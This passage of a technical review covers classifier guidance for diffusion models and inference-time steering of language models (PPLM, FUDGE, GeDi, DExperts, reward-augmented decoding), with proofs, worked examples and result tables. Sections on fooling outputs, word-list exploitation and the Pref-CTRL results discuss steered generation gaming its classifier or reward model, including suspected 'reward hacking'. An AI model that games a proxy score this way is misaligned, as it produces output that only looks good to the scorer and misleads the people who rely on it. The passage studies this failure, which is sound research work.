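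Sahu and colleagues prove a version of this for many dimensions. They assume that the data are bounded, as pixel values are, and that the classifier's log probability obeys limits on slope and curvature that the true one also obeys. If the KL error is then at most ε², the guidance error is at most about

d · ε / (σ² · P(y))

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here d is the number of dimensions, σ is the noise level and P(y) is how common the label is. In the proof, u is the difference between the true and estimated log probabilities. Integration by parts rewrites the average squared slope of u as an average of u itself times terms that involve slopes and curvatures. If u is small and the other terms are under control, the slope is small too.

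Under this guarantee, the KL error has to fall by a factor of 16 to halve the typical size of the gradient error, and Sahu and colleagues prove that no better dependence on ε is possible. The other factors can also be large. A 256×256 colour image has d = 196,608, although the squared error is summed over all those coordinates, so it is about ε for each one. With 1,000 equally common classes, 1/P(y) contributes another factor of 1,000. The guarantee also weakens as σ shrinks towards the end of generation.

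In a second simulation, they fitted smooth classifiers to two clusters of points, using between 50 and 5,000 examples, and both errors fell together. This is consistent with the theorem, but the fitted models were smooth by construction, so the result doesn't show whether neural classifiers meet the conditions. The theorem also covers only s = 1. A larger s multiplies the gradient error by s and the squared error by s², so at s = 10 the squared error is 100 times larger.

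### Slope errors in ordinary training

Ordinary training can also produce gradient errors, without anyone building in ripples on purpose. In *Denoising Likelihood Score Matching for Conditional Score-based Data Generation*, Chao, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier with cross-entropy on a toy problem, points that form two interlocking crescents, for which the true gradient can be computed. Averaged over five training runs, the gradient error rose as the cross-entropy fell.

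Their remedy is to train the slope as well. The program adds known noise to a training image x to get a noisy image x̃, so the direction back to the original is known: it is (x − x̃)/σ². The generator's own gradient accounts for part of that direction, and the new loss asks the classifier's gradient to account for the rest:

½ · ‖∇ log p̂(y|x̃) + ∇ log p(x̃) − (x − x̃)/σ²‖²

On average, the new loss differs from half the squared gradient error only by a constant, so minimizing one minimizes the other. Chao and colleagues kept cross-entropy as a second term because the new loss was unstable on its own.

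On the crescents, the average gradient error fell from about 0.20 to 0.065. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, the method improved the Fréchet inception distance (FID) from 4.10 to 2.25. FID measures how far generated images are from real ones as a group, so lower is better. Training a new classifier on the generated images and trying it on real ones tests the class content more directly. That classifier's accuracy rose from 38% to 58%. The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100, where FID improved from 4.52 to 3.86 and the accuracy rose from 15% to 28%.

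### Why noise smooths a classifier

Many practitioners use an existing classifier instead of training a special one. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (Shen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) studies this approach with a classifier trained only on clean images. At each step, the program subtracts the generator's noise estimate from the noisy image to get a guess at the finished picture. The classifier scores the guess, and the program computes the gradient of that score through both the classifier and the generator.

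Shen and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions on the loss, each late guidance step cuts the classifier's loss by a fixed proportion, provided that the generator's own changes to the image don't undo too much of the reduction. But guidance can fail even when the loss is low. They used ResNet-50, a common image classifier, to steer an ImageNet generator towards the class "indigo bird", and compared the loss with that of 100 real indigo bird photographs. The loss oscillated at first and then dropped quickly. It reached a low level both in a run where the guidance worked and in one where it failed and produced what this report calls a fooling output.

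Shen and colleagues blame the classifier's lack of smoothness. Their Proposition 3.2 takes any loss ℓ whose size never exceeds C, however jagged, and averages it over Gaussian noise z:

ℓ̂(x) = E[ℓ(x + σz)]

The slope of ℓ̂ is then at most C · √(2/π)/σ, or about 0.8C/σ. The slope is bounded because a small move in x shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds overlap almost completely and their averages are nearly equal. The proposition also limits how quickly the slope can change. The paper gives that limit as 2C/σ, but the last step of its proof yields 2C/σ².

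Averaging over the noise multiplies the height of the ripple sin(nx) by e^(−n²σ²/2). With σ = 0.01, a ripple with n = 1,000 shrinks by a factor of e^50 and effectively disappears, while one with n = 10 loses only half a percent of its height. Averaging therefore removes ripples much finer than the noise and barely changes broad ones.

When a classifier is trained on noisy images, the function it has to learn is already smooth, because the best possible prediction for a noisy image is an average over all the clean images that could have produced it. But the proposition doesn't show that the trained network is equally smooth. The rippled classifiers of Sahu and colleagues also have nearly perfect cross-entropy on noisy images, so training on noise discourages ripples without ruling them out. The benefit also fades as generation proceeds, because the limit on the slope rises from 0.8C at σ =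 1 to 80C at σ = 0.01.

The pictures in the paper support the general claim. Shen and colleagues started from random backgrounds and took 1,000 gradient steps towards the class "cock" or "goldfinch" without a generator. The classifier trained on noisy images produced something that looked like the target, while ResNet-50's result was unrecognizable.

### Random augmentation

A program could also smooth a classifier at generation time by averaging over noisy copies of the image, but it would need an impractical number of them. Shen and colleagues therefore average the gradient over a few random transformations of the guessed picture, which shift it, resize it, alter its colours or blank out a patch. These changes tend to disrupt a pattern that fools the classifier only when every pixel is in the right place, but they leave a bird recognisable as a bird. With ten transformations, the target's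 shape and colour began to appear in ResNet-50's accumulated gradients. In a test with another guidance network, the time per step rose only slightly, from 0.541 to 0.571 seconds.

They compared the method with four earlier ones that also use existing networks. On face generation, with 1,000 requests of each type, it came closest to the requested layouts, sketches and text descriptions, and it had the best FID for all three. Its lead in matching the request was clearest for sketches, where the distance from the request was 30.4 against 34.2 for the next best method, and negligible for text (10.72 against 10.78).

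On ImageNet, Shen and colleagues steered generation with a version of CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. They scored the results with a larger version to avoid rewarding images that only fooled the first. The new method scored 27.7 and the next best 25.9. Using a separate network for scoring is better than using the same one for both, but two versions of CLIP probably share some weaknesses. None of the methods could reliably follow prompts with phrases such as "left to" or "below", and Shen and colleagues attribute this to CLIP itself.

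These comparisons don't isolate the effect of augmentation, because the method also adapts the size of each gradient step. The paper says that misleading gradients can't be fully eliminated without further training.

### Scaling the gradient

Even a classifier with perfect slopes leaves a question about s. Dhariwal and Nichol justified multiplying the gradient by s with the claim that some constant Z always makes p(y|x)^s / Z a proper probability distribution over labels. Chao and colleagues prove that, in general, no such constant exists. Two labels are enough to see why. At s = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 become 0.25 and 0.25, which add up to 0.5, but 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.81 and 0.01, which add up to 0.82. Z therefore has to depend on x, and the gradient of a properly sharpened classifier has an extra term:

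s · ∇ log p(y|x) − ∇ log Z(x)

The missing term matters most once the classifier is fairly confident. With p = 0.9 and s = 10, a properly sharpened classifier would be certain to within one part in a billion, so its gradient would be practically zero and the steering would stop. Scaling alone instead makes the gradient ten times as large as the original. The steering therefore keeps raising the scores of outputs the classifier already accepts, and in that range fooling outputs increase relative to genuine ones.

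This objection concerns the Bayesian interpretation. The tilted distribution from the previous section still exists, because its normalizing sum runs over outputs instead of labels. But diffusion guidance with s above 1 doesn't sample exactly from that distribution either. At a noisy image, exact tilting averages p(y|x)^s over the finished images that might result, while scaling the gradient averages p(y|x) first and then raises the average to the power s. Suppose a half-formed picture is equally likely to become a perfect corgi (p = 1) or something else entirely (p = 0). Exact tilting gives 0.5 for every s, while scaling the gradient gives about 0.001 at s = 10. The two agree at s = 1, and Sahu and colleagues restrict their theorems to that case because it is unclear what distribution guidance targets at higher s.

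On the crescents, scaling raised the average gradient error from about 0.2 to 2.7. Some of that increase follows from the definition of the error, which Chao and colleagues measured against the unscaled true gradient. The samples got only slightly worse, with precision rising by about 0.01 and recall falling from 1.00 to 0.97. The harm was larger on CIFAR-10, where precision rose from 0.67 to 0.75 but recall fell from 0.61 to 0.49 and FID worsened from 4.10 to 12.48.

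Still, when Chao and colleagues computed precision separately for each class, so that an image of the wrong class no longer counted as a success, scaling reached 0.70, while their own method, with its better slopes, reached 0.56. Someone who wants unmistakable examples of a class and doesn't mind less variety therefore has a reason to use s above 1, even though the theory behind it is shaky.

### Methods that use no gradients

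Best-of-n and token reweighting only compare scores, so small, rapidly varying errors in the scores barely affect them. If every log score is correct to within δ, the difference between two candidates' log scores is correct to within 2δ. Under exact tilting, the odds between them are then wrong by a factor of at most e^(2sδ), an error of about 2% for δ = 0.001 and s = 10. Best-of-n can rank the worse of two candidates first only if their true log scores differ by less than 2δ.

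A slope is the difference between two scores divided by the distance between their points. As that distance shrinks, the possible error in the slope grows without limit. A program that chooses among complete texts or individual tokens never divides by a tiny distance, because these are separate items.

Token reweighting applies the classifier at every token, so errors can compound. If the odds are wrong by 2% in the same direction each time, the cumulative error reaches a factor of about seven after 100 tokens.

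Avoiding gradients removes errors caused by wrong slopes but not those caused by wrong scores, such as the scores of the fooling outputs in the previous section's worked example.

Producing text does not automatically remove the slope problem, because the hidden states that Dathathri and colleagues adjust can change by arbitrarily small amounts, just as pixels can.

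## Text experiments: pushing hidden states with a small classifier

The Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), by Dathathri and colleagues, was an early test of gradient steering on text. Before each new token, PPLM alters what GPT-2 has stored about the text so far. People judged its output with the steering on and off.

### One token, step by step

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each earlier token in every layer. The keys determine how much weight an earlier token gets when the model processes a later one, and the values carry the information passed between them. Dathathri and colleagues call this store H_t. Earlier tokens influence the next token only through H_t, so changing it changes how the existing text affects what GPT-2 writes next, without changing the text itself.

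Suppose the text so far is "The potato" and the target is positive sentiment. A forward pass gives GPT-2's probabilities for the next token. The classifier, a single layer, then scores the average of GPT-2's hidden states over the text, including an estimated state for the next token. The program hasn't chosen that token yet, so to estimate its state it feeds in a blend of all the candidates, weighted by their probabilities. The blend keeps the calculation differentiable, but it means the classifier scores a mixture of words that could never appear in a text.

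A backward pass then works out how each key and value would have to change to raise the score. The program keeps these changes in a correction ΔH_t, which starts at zero:

ΔH_t ← ΔH_t + α · g / ‖g‖^γ, where g = ∇ log p(a | H_t + ΔH_t)

Here g is the guidance gradient with respect to the correction, ‖g‖ is its length, α is the step size, and γ sets how much the gradient's length affects the step's length. After 3 to 10 updates, GPT-2 runs again with H_t + ΔH_t in place of H_t, and the program draws the next token from the ten most likely candidates in the new distribution. The procedure then repeats for the following token. Reversing the gradient's sign steers the text away from an attribute, such as toxicity.

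The step size and the number of updates together act as the guidance strength s, but the result isn't guaranteed to match a tilted distribution. For sentiment, Dathathri and colleagues set γ = 1, so every update has length α in each layer, however small the gradient is. The push therefore doesn't weaken once the classifier is confident, when its remaining errors can dominate the gradient.

For topics, they used a word list instead of a trained classifier. The score is the logarithm of the total probability that GPT-2 gives to the listed words as the next token. They wanted a listed word to appear at least once but not at every position, so the program divides by the largest gradient so far instead of the current one. It also changes only the keys and values of the last five tokens, which they found gave more fluent text.

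### Three protections and an untested warning

Dathathri and colleagues added three protections against the "adversarial or fooling examples" they had warned of. The first penalizes the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token distributions. This penalty enters the same gradient as the classifier's score, usually with a weight of 0.01.

The second mixes the two distributions. If p is GPT-2's unsteered probability for a token and p̃ the steered one, the program samples in proportion to

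p̃^c · p^(1−c) = p · (p̃/p)^c

with c between 0.8 and 0.95. This is a geometric mean that leans heavily towards the steered model. Suppose steering raises a token from 0.0001 to 0.5, a factor of 5,000. With c = 0.9 the factor is still about 2,100 before rescaling, so this is a light brake.

The third is a filter. For each finished sample, the program counts the distinct words, word pairs and word triples, divides each count by the length of the text, and averages the three results. It discards the sample if the average is below a threshold (0.85 for topics, 0.9 for sentiment). The filter catches text that repeats one word forty times, but not fluent text with the wrong sentiment. It needs several samples to choose from, so it isn't used when the program generates only one.

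The paper states this warning but doesn't test it directly. None of its ablations (experiments that switch parts of a method on and off) removes the KL term or the mixing, so they don't show how often unprotected steering would fool the classifier. The appendix does show what happens when only the step size α changes. With the opening "The potato" and the topic science, α runs from 0.0001 to 0.1, and 0.01 is the usual value. At 0.04 the text is still grammatical, though it discusses the electron structure of potatoes. At 0.05 it ends up repeating "experiment", which is on the word list, and at 0.1 the repetition starts within a few words. In another example, stopping the updates after 20 tokens gave readable text instead of a similar loop.

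These are single samples, so they don't give a failure rate. But only the step size changed, to five times the usual setting, so the KL term and the mixing were presumably still on and didn't prevent the collapse.

A page of "experiment experiment experiment" is degenerate and scores very well on the word list, but it may not count as a fooling output, since one could argue that it is on the topic of science. A test of unlikely pairings provides a clearer case. Given the opening "The pizza" and a word list for outer space, PPLM wrote about a restaurant's seating, with "space for an outdoor space space". The text scores high because the list contains the word "space", but it has nothing to do with astronomy. Uber AI's *Controlling Text Generation with Plug and Play Language Models* (2019), the blog post that accompanied the research, gives a step size three times the regular one for one set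 of unlikely pairings and notes that some samples began to repeat keywords.

### What people made of the steered text

The main ablation compares four variants: plain GPT-2, ranking without steering, steering without ranking, and both together. Ranking means generating ten samples, applying the repetition filter and keeping those that the classifier or word list scores highest (the top three for topics, the top one for sentiment). Each variant produced 420 texts across seven topics and 90 texts across two sentiments. Nine professional annotators compared the texts in pairs without knowing which variant had produced which text, and three of them judged each pair. They marked whether one text, both or neither showed the target topic or sentiment, and rated fluency from 1 to 5.

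| Variant | On topic (people) | Fluency, topic | Right sentiment (people) | Right sentiment (external classifier) | Fluency, sentiment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain GPT-2 | 11.1% | 3.60 | 19.3% | 52.2% | 3.54 |
| Ranking only | 15.8% | 3.68 | 41.5% | 62.2% | 3.65 |
| Steering only | 46.9% | 3.39 | 39.6% | 64.4% | 2.79 |
| Steering and ranking | 51.7% | 3.52 | 73.7% | 78.8% | 3.29 |

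Topic steering raised relevance by 36 points and lowered fluency by only 0.21, while sentiment steering gained 20 points and lowered fluency by 0.75. Steering was also stronger in the sentiment runs, which used ten updates at α = 0.03 over the whole text, compared with three at 0.01 for topics.

Perplexity, the usual automatic measure of fluency, did not reflect the loss of quality. It measures how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is supposed to be better. On the sentiment texts, it improved slightly, from 42.1 for plain GPT-2 to 41.8 for steering only, while the human rating dropped by three quarters of a point. These texts were worse without being less probable on average, at least under the older GPT model used for scoring, whereas the warning about fooling examples concerns text that drifts into low-probability regions.

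Nearly all of the average gain from steering alone came from positive sentiment, which rose from 3.7% to 41.5%. Negative sentiment went from 34.8% to 37.8%. With a third classifier, for clickbait, the score went from 36.3% to 33.3%, and fluency fell from 3.46 to 2.85. With 45 texts per attribute, each in three comparisons, a difference of three points is about four comparisons, so the negative sentiment and clickbait scores are best read as unchanged. For negative text, ranking ten unsteered samples worked much better than steering one, reaching 54.8% with a fluency of 3.71.

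Steering and ranking together reached 72.6% for negative text and 60.7% for clickbait, well above ranking alone. One explanation is that steering makes samples more variable, producing more strong hits and more failures, which the classifier can then tell apart. That would fit the earlier argument that a classifier can score samples reliably even where its gradients are unreliable. Some of the improvement may come from the repetition filter, though, because the ablation switches the filter and the ranking on together.

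The reported topic figures are inconsistent. The appendix gives 4.7% for space and 5.8% for computers under steering alone, which makes the average across the seven topics about 34%, not 46.9%. Misplaced decimal points would explain the gap, since 47% and 58% bring the average back to roughly the reported value. But Dathathri and colleagues also describe these two topics as harder to control, so the low figures may be correct. Steering beats ranking with either set of figures.

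Ranking PPLM's steered samples is a further search for text that the same classifier scores highly. Adding this step raised human-judged accuracy from 39.6% to 73.7%. Accuracy should have fallen if steering had already passed the point where higher classifier scores mean worse text, so PPLM had not passed that point at these settings.

### Why the gap between judges proves little

The external classifier in the table was trained on a different set of film reviews and was not used for steering. It gives higher scores than the human annotators in every row, but the gap is largest (33 points) for unsteered GPT-2 and shrinks to 5 points with steering and ranking. If steering had exploited both classifiers, producing texts that fooled them but not people, the gap should have widened.

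The classifier and human scores also differ because the classifier has to choose between positive and negative, while an annotator can answer "neither". On neutral text, the classifier will be right about half the time, since half of the targets were positive and half negative. The human score also depends on which systems are being compared. Steering with ranking got 73.7% in the ablation but 61.1% when annotators compared it with a weighted-decoding baseline, which reweights the next token directly. Even CTRL, a language model trained from the start to follow style codes, scored 96.6% with the external classifier and 76.7% with people.

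The results tables leave out the steering classifier's own scores for the finished texts, which would be more informative. Madotto, Ishii and colleagues (2020) report such scores for a related case in *Plug-and-Play Conversational Models*. They applied PPLM to DialoGPT, a conversational model trained on Reddit threads, with six attributes such as positive, sport and question. For each reply, they generated ten candidates and kept the one that the steering classifier scored highest. That classifier assigned the intended attribute to 73.3% of the chosen replies, while separately trained classifiers did so for 49.5%.

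Some of that difference may well be exploitation, but one would expect a gap even without it. *Mix and Match* (2022) notes that a method will naturally score high on the classifier it samples from, and adds external classifiers for a fairer comparison. The classifiers in the DialoGPT experiment also had weaknesses. The external sentiment classifier was trained on Amazon product reviews, which are very different from chat. The steering classifier for sentiment scored only 47 out of 100 on held-out test sentences with five grades of sentiment (the best system at the time scored 55.5). To attribute the gap to steering, one would have to subtract the disagreement between the same two classifiers on unsteered replies.

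In paired comparisons, annotators found PPLM's replies more consistent with the intended attribute than those of plain DialoGPT or weighted decoding, and the differences were statistically significant. The methods did not differ significantly in how human the annotators found their replies.

Madotto and colleagues also varied the step size and the number of updates. The replies stopped being fluent when the combination of the two went past a certain point. The range of settings that gave fluent replies with the right attribute was smaller for negative sentiment than for positive, which matches the weak result for negative sentiment on GPT-2.

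### What a word list rewards

*PPLM Revisited*, a 2022 replication from the ICLR Blog Track, used the potato prompt again, this time with the military word list. With the published code and default settings, only one of three texts contained a military word, and it read more like cooking. After tuning, all three contained military words, but the words had no real connection to potatoes.

The replication also tried 400 random combinations of settings on 31 pairings of prompt and word list. Larger steps lowered perplexity, which should indicate more fluent text, but they also made the text more repetitive, probably because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Tuning PPLM by perplexity alone would therefore push it towards the loops shown in the original paper's appendix.

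Word lists have a bias of their own. The score is the log of a sum of probabilities, and its gradient is

∇ log Σ p_i = Σ (p_i / Σ p_j) · ∇ log p_i

so each word pulls in proportion to how likely it already is. If "sport" is fifty times as likely as "classify", it counts fifty times as much. The replication tested this with a list of four words, "sport", "classify", "representation" and "instance", and most of the texts were about sport. Giving the rarer words more weight moved the output towards technical subjects. No classifier error is involved here. The list treats any of its words as success, and steering takes the cheapest one.

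Prompts controlled the topic better than word lists did. PPLM produced vaguely technical text when given a list of fifty machine-learning terms and no prompt, but GPT-2 wrote about machine learning without a list when given one opening sentence about a model trained on the Iris dataset.

The clearest measured case of exploitation in these experiments is an attempt to make text simpler. The replication steered towards the 1,000 most common English words, using 25 prompts and keeping the best-scoring of five samples for each. The share of common words rose from 61% to 79%. Readability hardly moved, and the four formulas disagreed about the direction:

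| Measure | Unsteered | Steered | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flesch Reading Ease | 69 | 70.8 | slightly easier |
| Coleman-Liau | 7.6 | 6.1 | easier |
| Gunning-Fog | 10.6 | 11.7 | harder |
| ARI | 9.8 | 10.3 | slightly harder |

The proxy score improved a good deal, but the target quality did not clearly improve, though readability formulas are crude and 25 texts is a small sample. On some technical prompts, the steered texts did use fewer specialist terms. The list contained only lowercase forms, and at a large step size GPT-2 began starting its sentences with lowercase letters, which is a smaller example of the same problem.

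Other teams that reran PPLM as a baseline had to retune it. *GeDi* (2020) tried step sizes from 0.04 to 0.35 for sentiment on a larger version of GPT-2 and chose 0.25, about eight times the original. *FAST* (2022) used a different generator, found the output repetitive, and added a penalty on repeated words. A safe step size for one generator is therefore a poor guide for another.

### The same mechanism in larger models

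The GPT-2 results are dated, since they come from a small 2019 model whose loss of fluency doesn't show how much a current model would lose. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) notes that researchers mostly tried this generation of methods on models about the size of GPT-2. The mechanism has lasted, along with the rise and fall that comes with it. A small network's gradient still edits the hidden states of a much larger one.

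In *Beyond Linear Steering*, Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025) steered models of 3 and 7 billion parameters towards tones and debating styles, using a classifier with two hidden layers of 256 units each. In one test on the 3-billion-parameter model, they varied the step size and took up to ten steps. A language model graded the results for style and coherence. With small steps, the grade kept improving as they took more. With medium steps, it peaked after a few, and with large steps, coherence collapsed and the grade fell to zero.

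Oozeer and colleagues' method increases the classifier's raw logits rather than its log probabilities. When it steers towards one style without steering away from another, it is therefore open to the problem Srinivas and Fleuret described, in which training doesn't determine the part of the gradient that all the logits share. Oozeer and colleagues also compared a second classifier, not used for steering, with a language-model judge. They chose the 15 cases where this classifier's scores for their method and a simpler one differed most, and the judge agreed with the classifier on the better method in 10. Coin flips would agree at least that often about 15% of the time.

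*Pref-CTRL* (Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi, 2026) uses generators of 7 and 8 billion parameters. It trains a small value network to predict, from hidden states, the score that a large reward model will give the finished reply. It then adjusts the hidden states along the small network's gradient for 100 steps per token. On the 8-billion-parameter generator, the reward model's score peaked at about 100 steps and a step size of 0.5. Pushing further lowered that score, even though the small network had been trained to predict it. The decline near the peak was gentle.

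One of their variants adds a training term that widens the value network's margin between preferred and rejected replies. On a set of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, this raised the 7-billion-parameter generator's average reward slightly, from −5.41 to −5.36. But when three language-model judges compared its replies with ones that people had preferred, each chose the generator's replies less often than before, by 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points. Ashrafi and colleagues suggest over-optimization and "reward hacking" as the cause. That is plausible, since the reward rose while the judges' preference fell, but the differences are small, and testing the explanation would require the value network's own scores on the same replies.

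## Text experiments: reweighting the next token

Token reweighting leaves the generator's hidden states alone and changes only the draw of the next token, with a weight that depends on the wanted attribute:

steered probability ∝ p(token | text so far) · weight^s

The program needs only a model's output probabilities, so it can steer a model accessed through an online service. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) did this with GPT-3 Ada, whose interface showed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step. The chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts fell from 52% to 11%.

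### Where the weights come from

In FUDGE, the weight is the classifier's forecast for the finished text. With x_i for the candidate token and a for the attribute, the formula is

P(x_i | x_1…x_(i−1), a) ∝ P(a | x_1…x_i) · P(x_i | x_1…x_(i−1))

Yang and Klein trained the classifier on every prefix of each labelled text, giving each prefix the label of the whole text. A formal letter of 50 tokens becomes 50 training examples labelled "formal". The resulting weights favour words that lead towards the attribute as well as words that already show it. When steered towards the topic of space, GPT-2 wrote about a "mysterious ship". "Ship" was not on the list of space words, but the phrase led easily to "Earth", which was on the list.

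*GeDi* gets its classifier from a small language model that can write in two modes, such as positive and negative reviews. With c for the wanted mode, c̄ for the opposite one and x for the text including the candidate, Bayes' rule gives

P(c | x) = P(c) · P(x | c) / [P(c) · P(x | c) + P(c̄) · P(x | c̄)]

and the program raises this probability to a power, usually 30. A language model computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary at once, so two passes are enough to score every candidate. An ordinary reward model has to score each candidate separately, a cost that the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) names as the main limitation of token-level guidance. Comparing the two modes also cancels whatever they share. A model trained on film reviews expects the word "cinematic" in both modes, so the word gains little from the comparison.

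DExperts has no explicit classifier. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on text with the attribute (the expert) and another on text without it (the anti-expert). The program adds the difference between their logits to the generator's own logits z:

softmax(z + α · (z⁺ − z⁻))

This is the same as multiplying the generator's probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α, where P⁺ and P⁻ are the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities for the token. Wang and colleagues survey decoding methods and identify the same subtraction in newer techniques, including one that contrasts a model's predictions made with and without a source document.

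*Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023) uses a reward model with scores ρ between 0 and 1. The method adds β · ρ to each candidate's logit, which multiplies its probability by e^(βρ), so β corresponds to s.

### One choice at two strengths

Suppose the text so far is "The soup was" and only three tokens are possible. The classifier learned positive sentiment from film reviews, so it scores "gripping" above "delicious".

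| Next token | Generator | Classifier | Steered, s = 1 | Steered, s = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cold | 60% | 0.20 | 27% | 0% |
| delicious | 39% | 0.80 | 71% | 18% |
| gripping | 1% | 0.95 | 2% | 82% |

At s = 1, the steering does what the user wants. At s = 30, the generated text usually describes the soup as "gripping", which is loosely positive but makes no sense.

The same number can mean very different amounts of steering in different methods. If the text so far is neutral, classifier probabilities of 0.80 and 0.95 correspond to DExperts ratios of 4 and 19. A probability can't exceed 1, so 0.95 is only 1.19 times 0.80, but 19 is nearly five times 4. With α = 3.2, the value that Liu and colleagues used for sentiment, DExperts would give "gripping" 79%, almost as much as the classifier gives it at s = 30.

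The result also depends on when the program discards unlikely tokens. DExperts first keeps the smallest set of tokens that together hold 90% of the generator's probability, then steers. Here "cold" and "delicious" make up that set, so "gripping" cannot be chosen at any value of α. FUDGE keeps the generator's 200 most likely tokens, which would leave "gripping" in.

### Results at the chosen settings

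Each row below compares unsteered with steered text. The rows aren't comparable with one another, even where the generator is the same, because the measurements differ. For example, the last two rows both use Perspective, a commercial toxicity detector that changed between the two studies.

| Method and task | Steering model | Generator | Attribute | Perplexity | Distinct word pairs | Fluency (people) |
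| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FUDGE, topic | small recurrent network | 345 million | 0.22 → 0.59 related topic words per text | 37.1 → 40.7 | 0.78 → 0.75 | 4.11 → 4.30 of 5 |
| GeDi, less toxicity | 345 million | 1.5 billion | 1.45 → 1.17 on a 3-point toxicity scale (people) | – | – | 3.23 → 3.44 of 4 |
| DExperts, less toxicity | two of 774 million | 774 million | 52% → 13% chance of toxic text in 25 tries | 25.5 → 32.4 | 0.85 → 0.84 | level with GPT-2 |
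| Reward-augmented decoding, less toxicity (β = 100) | 124 million | 774 million | 26% → 0.5% chance of toxic text in 25 tries | 11.3 → 13.7 | 0.85 → 0.81 | – |

The topic measure in the first row is harder to game than a count of the listed words. For each listed word, Yang and Klein counted only a close relative that the steering never used. People agreed with the result, judging 78% of the steered texts to be on topic, compared with 16% of the unsteered ones.

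Their poetry task shows that perplexity is a poor measure of quality. Steering GPT-2 towards correct couplets raised perplexity from 44 to 71 and lowered an automatic grammar score from 0.52 to 0.44. But Shakespeare's own lines had a perplexity of 334 and a grammar score of 0.29, because the scoring models were trained on modern English.

*GeDi* also tested whether a classifier trained on film reviews could steer fiction. Annotators rated continuations of book openings for positivity on a scale of 1 to 5. Unsteered GPT-2 scored 3.18. Positive steering raised this to 3.65, and negative steering lowered it to 1.98. The texts still read like books (4.19 out of 5 with positive steering and 4.02 with negative, against 4.18 without steering). The small model could steer GPT-2 on fiction even though, when it wrote the continuations itself, more than 60% of them resembled film reviews.

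In DExperts, smaller steering models controlled toxicity about as well as larger ones. Experts with 124 million parameters reduced the chance of toxic text to 12%, compared with 13% for experts with 774 million, although perplexity was higher (38.2 against 32.4). Training on about 650 toxic comments was enough to bring toxicity down to roughly GeDi's level. Human ratings showed a smaller difference than the automatic measure did. In paired comparisons, people judged DExperts less toxic than GPT-2 only 10% more often than the reverse. The results probably differ because the automatic measure depends on the most toxic of 25 texts, while people compared single texts, most of which were probably harmless anyway.

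Steering against the prompt was harder. DExperts raised the share of positive continuations from 50% to 94% with neutral openings, but only to 36% with openings that GPT-2 had always continued negatively. Perplexity rose from 29 to 46 across the sentiment experiments.

### Turning up the strength

Yang and Klein kept s at 1, and *GeDi* chose its exponent by looking at samples and checking them with a separate classifier. Liu and colleagues varied α between −3.4 and 3.4 on neutral prompts. Sentiment and perplexity changed smoothly together, and they settled on 3.2 because further gains in sentiment brought increasingly large losses in fluency.

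Deng and Raffel published the most detailed figures. The table shows their toxicity results for GPT-2 Large, with the program choosing among the generator's 20 or 50 most likely tokens. The toxicity column gives the average score of the most toxic of 25 continuations.

| β | Toxicity (20 tokens) | Distinct word pairs (20 tokens) | Perplexity (20 tokens) | Perplexity (50 tokens) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
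| 10 | 0.265 | 0.81 | 12.5 | 16.9 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 0.81 | 13.1 | 17.6 |
| 100 | 0.148 | 0.81 | 13.7 | 19.0 |
| 200 | 0.114 | 0.79 | 15.9 | 23.6 |
| 300 | 0.099 | 0.76 | 20.0 | 32.8 |

Increasing β from 10 to 50 lowers toxicity by 0.082 and raises perplexity by about half a point. Increasing it from 200 to 300 lowers toxicity by only 0.015 and raises perplexity by four points. The gains in positive sentiment also shrink as β increases. With negative openings and 20 candidates, the share of positive continuations rises from 20% at β = 10 to 35% at β = 20, but only from 51% to 53% between β = 50 and 60.

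The damage is smaller than the reward model's error would suggest. On test comments, its mean squared error was 0.0147, so a typical error was about 0.12. At β = 100, an error of that size in the difference between two tokens' predicted rewards would change their relative odds by a factor of e^12, or about 160,000. Some of the error cancels because all the candidates share the same preceding text. Limiting the candidates to GPT-2's 20 most likely tokens probably explains most of the remaining discrepancy, since even the worst of them is usually tolerable. With 50 candidates, toxicity at β = 300 was still 0.099, but perplexity rose from 20.0 to 32.8.

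The same 124-million-parameter reward model also steered LLaMA models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. At β = 200, toxicity fell from about 0.34 to between 0.185 and 0.197 for all four sizes, so steering worked about as well on a generator over 500 times larger than the reward model as on one 56 times larger. Steering added about 3% to the largest model's computation. Raising β to 500 for that model lowered toxicity to 0.133, but perplexity nearly tripled, from 10.4 to 28.6, and the share of distinct word pairs fell from 0.80 to 0.70.

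LLaMA needed a larger β than GPT-2 for the same reduction. Deng and Raffel suspect that the tokenizers, which split text into tokens, are the cause. The reward model shares GPT-2's tokenizer but not LLaMA's, so with LLaMA it has to score sequences split in unfamiliar ways, which may distort its scores.

### Attribute collapse

In *Air-Decoding*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2023) called a rapid loss of fluency "attribute collapse". It occurs once the guidance strength, s, passes a critical value, and words associated with the attribute get much higher weights than ordinary function words. In their example, where the text so far is "The painting" and the target is positive sentiment, the classifier gives "good" 0.909 and "of" 0.375. At s = 1, that favours "good" by a factor of 2.4, which the generator can outweigh by giving the grammatical word "of" a higher probability. At s = 10, the factor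 is about 7,000.

Exponential reweighting alone is enough to make the change look sudden. In the soup example, the share of "gripping" rises from 2% at s = 1 to about 13% at s = 10 and 82% at s = 30. In a longer text the effect can compound, because the generator predicts each word from a context that includes the odd words already chosen.

Zhong and colleagues compared several methods on versions of GPT-2. A separately trained classifier measured accuracy, and three annotators rated 100 texts per task from 1 to 5 for relevance, meaning how well a text shows the wanted attribute.

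| Task | Method | Accuracy | Perplexity | Relevance (people) | Fluency (people) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment | GeDi | 94.2% | 170 | 3.38 | 2.60 |
| Sentiment | DExperts | 94.7% | 52 | 3.51 | 3.02 |
| Sentiment | Air-Decoding | 96.8% | 27 | 4.03 | 3.96 |
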